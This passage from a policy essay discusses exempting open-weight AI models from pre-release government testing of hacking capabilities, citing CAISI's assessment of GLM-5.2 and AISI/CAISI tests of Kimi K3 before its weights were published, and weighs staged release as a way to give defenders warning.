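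The exemption is reasonable as long as open models trail the frontier, because by the time one is released, the government has had the chance to test a closed model with about the same hacking ability, and defenders have had some warning. But the exemption applies to open models however capable they are, so one that reached the frontier would be exempt even though no one had tested anything like it. Testing before release would also matter more for that model than for a closed one, because its developer could not correct a mistake afterwards.

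Voluntary tests would not have bound Chinese developers. Governments don't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and dated its assessment 8 July, about three weeks after the release. The assessment is useful to defenders but came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

The release of Kimi K3 suggests a way round this. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it in between and released their preliminary results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. A developer at the frontier could deliberately sell access first, let outsiders test the model and warn defenders, and publish the weights later. This would create the lag that open models have so far had by default.

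Delaying open release would work only until another developer published an equally capable model, and the delay would have to be long enough for testing and repairs. Eleven days gave the two institutes time for a small set of hacking tests. If the makers of important software need months to fix what a new model can break, the developer would have to keep its best model closed for months, and by then it would probably no longer be the best.
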